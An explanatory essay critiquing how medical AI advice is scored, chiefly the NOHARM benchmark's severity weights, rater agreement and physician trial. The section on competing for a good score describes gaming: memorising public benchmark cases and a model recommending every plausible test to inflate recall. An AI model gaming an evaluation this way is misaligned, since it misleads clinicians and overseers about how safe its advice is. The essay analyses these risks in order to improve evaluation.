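The fourth reply is dangerous and correctly gets the highest score. The third is just as dangerous but scores 0, because none of its words are on the list. The first could save the patient's life, but it scores higher than the third. It also scores higher than the second, which gives the same advice in words that aren't on the list.

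The score also doesn't separate right instructions from wrong ones. "Stop warfarin five days before surgery" and "Start warfarin five days before surgery" both score 1.26, so the metric would fail Li and colleagues' discrimination test for radiology metrics. A dose of 50 mg scores the same as a dose of 5 mg. Leaving out a penicillin allergy adds nothing to an answer's score.

Doshi acknowledges most of this. The paper doesn't claim to detect hallucinations or judge whether advice is correct, and it treats risky language as a signal, not proof, of an error. The score's name is therefore misleading, because a completely accurate answer can have a high "hallucination" score.

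The trial used 200 synthetic prompts built from templates and three sizes of an old model, FLAN-T5. The largest version used urgent language in 33.5 per cent of its answers and the smallest in 0.5 per cent. Doshi presents such differences as different risk profiles. But several of the prompts describe symptoms that could need emergency care, so the larger model may have given better advice, which nobody checked. A newer small model, Phi-3-mini, had an average score of 0.36, which is equally hard to interpret.

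Doshi also measures how similar each answer is to the question, to find risky language that has little to do with the patient's problem. This similarity measure wouldn't catch the third reply, because it repeats much of the patient's wording.

A list of phrases is more useful for deciding which answers a person should read. A clinic could have a pharmacist check every non-urgent reply that contains a dose or names a high-alert drug, whether or not the reply is likely to be wrong. The clinic would still need another way to find replies that give harmful reassurance or leave out warnings.

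### Weighting the action

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had doctors rate the harm of particular actions. Their benchmark, NOHARM, starts from written consultations in which a primary care doctor at Stanford asked a specialist for advice. The version of July 2026 works like this:

1. Physicians chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details to protect patients' privacy. They also approved ten variants of each case, with changes that shouldn't affect the right advice, which adds 1,000 items.
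2. Eight LLMs proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Merging duplicates left 4,249 options.
3. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every option from 1 to 9. This produced 12,747 ratings.
4. A model under test writes its advice freely. An LLM grader matches that advice to the options for the case and decides whether the model addressed each one fully, partly or not at all.

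The scale covers harm from doing something and harm from leaving it out.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | The action is inappropriate, and taking it could do severe (1), moderate (2) or mild (3) harm |
| 4, 5, 6 | Uncertain |
| 7, 8, 9 | The action is appropriate, and omitting it could do mild (7), moderate (8) or severe (9) harm |

Mild, moderate and severe options have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Severity-weighted precision is the share, by weight, of the model's matched recommendations that the experts considered appropriate. Severity-weighted recall is the share, by weight, of the appropriate options that the model covered. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

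Suppose a case has five appropriate options. Omitting one could do severe harm, omitting another moderate harm, and omitting any of the other three mild harm. The weights of the five options add up to 35.

| Plan | Ordinary recall | Weighted recall | Weighted precision | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything except the severe option | 0.80 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| B: only the severe and moderate options | 0.40 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
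| C: all five, plus an action that could do severe harm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Plan A scores higher than plan B on ordinary recall, although it leaves out the most important step. Weighting reverses that order, but plan C still scores higher than plan A because its good advice partly offsets a recommended action that could cripple the patient.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by flagging safety-critical errors separately, so a good overall grade can't cancel the flag. Raters set the flag by comparing the answer with safety requirements written in advance for that case. As a similar safeguard, NOHARM also reports the share of cases with potential for severe harm. Plans A and C would both count towards that share.

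The score can be lenient in other ways. A model can get half credit for recommending the right drug at a different dose, which seems generous if the dose is ten times too high. Precision also covers only recommendations that match a listed option, so a dangerous recommendation that none of the eight LLMs had proposed wouldn't lower precision.

### Doing nothing

Wu and colleagues studied 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following the advice could do severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system, with the clinical tools at the lower end. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, none of which a consistency check would have found.

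For comparison, the researchers scored an imaginary system that never recommends anything. It could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, more than any of the models. The abstention scores discussed earlier treat "I don't know" as harmless, which would be a bad assumption for these patients.

A severe omission is possible only in the 37 per cent of cases where doing nothing would be severely harmful, because doing nothing omits every appropriate action. A system that failed in 24.6 per cent of all cases, mostly through omissions, therefore failed in a large share of that 37 per cent.

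The 1,000 variants add less information than their number suggests, because a model that gets a case wrong tends to get its variants wrong too. Wu and colleagues put the correlation between results on the same case at 0.5 to 0.85. Each case has 11 versions, so a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 10 × the correlation. The 1,100 items therefore give about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones, and small gaps between systems are weak evidence that one is better.

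An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe, which lowers the harm rates. But the LLM grader often marks an action as omitted when the answer implies it without stating it, which raises them. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates of real clinical events.

### What 95.5 per cent agreement means

Wu and colleagues report that the experts were concordant on 95.5 per cent of the appropriate and inappropriate options, but concordance here means only that the highest and lowest of the three ratings were no more than two points apart. Infobae's *De diagnósticos complejos a urgencias* (2026) presents this figure as a sign of broad consensus among the doctors.

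Suppose three doctors rate the same blood test 7, 8 and 9. They agree that the model should recommend it, but one thinks omitting it could do mild harm, one moderate and one severe. NOHARM counts their ratings as concordant, even though a severe omission has 24 times the weight of a mild one. The same happens whenever all three doctors agree that an action is appropriate, because their ratings all fall between 7 and 9 even if they disagree about severity.

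By a stricter measure, 84 per cent of ratings showed perfect or near-perfect agreement. But near-perfect includes ratings of 8, 8 and 9, where the doctors still disagree about whether the harm would be moderate or severe. The figures are good evidence that specialists agree on what to do, but weaker evidence that they agree on how much harm a mistake would cause.

An option counts as a severe error only if all the raters choose "severe". Otherwise it drops to a lower tier, so one alarmed doctor can't make it count as severe. But the rule can also underrate a serious error. If two doctors think an omission could be fatal and the third disagrees, it counts as moderate, with a weight of 8 instead of 24.

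### 101 physicians

NOHARM also includes a randomised study of whether AI helps doctors avoid these errors. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 generalist physicians in the United States and gave each six cases. For two cases they could use only conventional resources such as internet searches, for two they could chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The researchers scored the 606 written plans the same way as the models' answers.

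Physicians scored modestly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but still below the leading models working alone. Many hardly used the AI. When they consulted GPT-5.4, they averaged 1.8 exchanges per case and often left out appropriate recommendations it had made. Physicians who used AI did better than those who didn't, but they chose whether to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

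If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either alone. This is partly because adding recommendations can raise recall but can't lower it, and recall was the weaker score for nearly every model. Many of the omissions were also of counselling and follow-up, which an experienced doctor might arrange without writing it down. The study shows that AI helped doctors write more complete plans, but not how many patients the shorter plans would have harmed.

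### Who chooses the weights

In NOHARM, doctors rate each error as mild, moderate or severe, and researchers weighted these 1, 8 and 24. They tried many combinations and chose the lowest weights at which small changes to the weights barely affected the ranking of models, so the 24 isn't an estimate that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm. Their criterion was a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.95, which means that, ignoring ties, about one pair of models in 40 changes places.

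This is a sensible way to get a steady leaderboard, but a steady ranking may not reflect anyone's view of harm. The weights treat three moderate errors as equal to one severe error, which a patient might find absurd if the severe error meant losing a leg.

An error's harm tier can depend on the judgment of one or two people. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sorted harmful medical advice into five levels, from no harm to death. Two clinicians rated some items, but only one rated the others. Its scale at least has a separate level for death, whereas NOHARM's highest tier is "severe".

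An LLM would be a cheaper source of weights, but its ratings of severity may differ from people's. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared ratings by people and LLMs on the same 64 test items, which contained different kinds of error. People rated colour errors very differently from the baseline kind of error, while GPT-4o did not clearly distinguish the two. But in Ellis and colleagues' test of speech-recognition errors, Gemini's labels matched clinicians' labels well after a program had tuned its instructions for that task. An LLM's weights therefore need checking against experts' judgments for each new use.

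### Whether the ranking survives

The choice of weights matters when systems have different strengths. In the first version of NOHARM, according to Infobae, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on safety, a tool called LiSA 1.0 led on completeness, and OpenAI's o3-mini was among the best at restraint but left out important actions. LiSA came first overall, with 62.3 per cent to Gemini's 59.9, but someone who cared mainly about avoiding dangerous recommendations might have chosen Gemini.

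Several studies report that their results hold under other weights, but they usually test a narrow range. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) scores systems that help panels of specialists choose cancer treatments. It gives the largest weight, 0.30 of the total, to approving an unsupported therapy. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers changed each weight by 0.05, but for the most dangerous error, that covers only weights from 0.25 to 0.35. A hospital that wanted to give that error half the total weight would have to recalculate the scores. *IatroBench* tested a wider change by removing the urgency weights, and three of the hypotheses held both with and without them.

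Weighting errors by harm may change the scores a lot even if the ranking of methods stays the same. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) measures how many medical image questions a system can answer while keeping its error rate below a limit. It compares equal weights with weights of 1, 3 and 9 for low, moderate and high harm. The order of the methods hardly changed, but on one dataset, with a limit of 20 per cent, the steeper weights roughly halved the share of questions each method could answer. On that dataset, a buyer could choose a method without the weights but would need them to decide how much work to automate.

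Scores from different versions of a benchmark aren't comparable either. ZDNet Korea's *AI 의사 못 믿겠네…심각한 오류 4건 중 3건이 '진단 누락'* reports that in the first version of NOHARM, doing nothing was dangerous in one in 3.5 cases, or about 29 per cent. In the July 2026 version, the figure was 37 per cent. Doing nothing can't have become more dangerous, so the difference must come from changes to the benchmark.

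### Cost and coverage

NOHARM needed 12,747 expert ratings, or about 127 per case. At one minute each, they would have taken 212 hours, not counting the time physicians spent choosing and editing the cases. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) proposes juries of LLMs instead, because annotation by physicians is hard to scale.

The ratings are reusable, like the reference translations for BLEU, which makes their cost less of an obstacle. Once doctors have rated the options, a program can grade any number of new models. Doctors judge the harm, so NOHARM's LLM grader only has to recognise which actions an answer recommends. It agreed with physicians on this about as well as they agreed with one another (average kappas of 0.80 and 0.78). However, doctors would have to rate options again when treatment guidelines change.

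NOHARM's limited coverage is harder to fix. Its cases are mostly puzzling but non-urgent outpatient problems, and the specialists' views come largely from academic hospitals. The results may not apply to an emergency department or to a system that writes discharge letters. They don't apply at all to law or finance, where someone would first have to decide how harmful a missed filing deadline is compared with a citation to an overruled case. The experts also rated only medical harm to the patient, so an unnecessary scan that costs a family its savings may count as mild or uncertain.

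### Competing for a good score

Vendors were advertising their NOHARM results within weeks. AMBOSS, which sells an AI search tool to doctors, said it had the lowest severe-error rate of any system, 2.9 per cent. Mullie (2026) promoted his own employer's ranking in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*. The benchmark paper found no statistically significant differences in severe-error rates among the four clinical tools, so any lead that one claims over the others could be due to chance.

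OpenEvidence (2026) pointed out that the benchmark had not been peer reviewed and told readers to be sceptical of it. In the same press release, it advertised another result from the study, that physicians who could use any tool chose OpenEvidence in 22.3 per cent of their responses, but this result measures popularity with physicians, not harm.

Companies that care so much about a score have a reason to train for it. Wu and colleagues keep 70 per cent of their cases private. To test what would happen if a developer memorised the public cases, they gave two models the answers to them. Both models did almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, so this kind of cheating would be easy to spot. None of the systems they evaluated showed that pattern.

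Keeping some cases private doesn't prevent developers from learning what the score rewards. A model could recommend every plausible test and follow-up appointment, which would raise its recall on public and private cases alike. Its precision would fall only if it recommended listed actions that experts had rated inappropriate or uncertain. Wu and colleagues found that penalising long answers barely changed the ranking, so length doesn't seem to explain the current results. That could change once developers start to optimise for the benchmark.

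The other two scores are easier to game. A model could lower its RSHS by writing "call an ambulance" instead of "call 911". A developer who sets the risk levels for a risk-weighted mean could assign low levels to the questions its model gets wrong.

### Potential and actual harm

NOHARM rates advice by what would happen if someone followed it exactly and did nothing else. In the risk formula, this sets both the chance that an error goes uncaught and the chance that someone acts on it to 1. The result is useful for comparing advice, but it can differ greatly from the harm patients suffer.

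In a pilot at a Stanford hospital, doctors reviewed 100 AI-written summaries of patients' stays. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the doctors found omissions in 25 per cent of the summaries and hallucinations in 2 per cent, but rated 88 per cent as having no potential for harm. They thought one summary was likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent reviewers then decided it posed no risk. The doctors were treating these patients and could fill in what was missing, whereas a generalist who asks a specialist for advice may not know what the answer left out. This may be why omissions look so much worse in NOHARM.

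Fewer errors don't always lead to measurably healthier patients. In *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, Sofi describes a study of nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi. An AI system that warned clinicians about possible mistakes reduced diagnostic errors by 16 per cent and treatment errors by 13 per cent, but the outcomes patients reported showed no statistically significant difference. Many errors may have been harmless, or patients may have recovered despite them. Severe harm could also be too rare to show up in such reports, so the result doesn't prove that the system had no effect on patients' health.

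Two deaths in the study might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the warnings. At first, clinicians ignored more than 35 per cent of critical warnings. A score for the quality of the warnings would not have shown whether anyone read them.

### What the ordinary scores can still do

Severe errors are rare, which makes it hard to see whether they have become more common. Suppose a hospital runs the old and new versions of its letter-writing system on the same 1,000 records. A consistency check flags 40 letters from the old version and 80 from the new one. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. But if the number of letters with a severe error rose from one to two, nobody could tell from that whether the new version was worse.

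The hospital can run this check overnight after every update, without asking a doctor to rate anything. The extra flags may be trivial mistakes or true statements that the records don't contain, but they show the hospital which letters to read before it releases the new version. Some patients' letters are harder to write than others, so comparing both versions on the same records also makes the comparison fairer.
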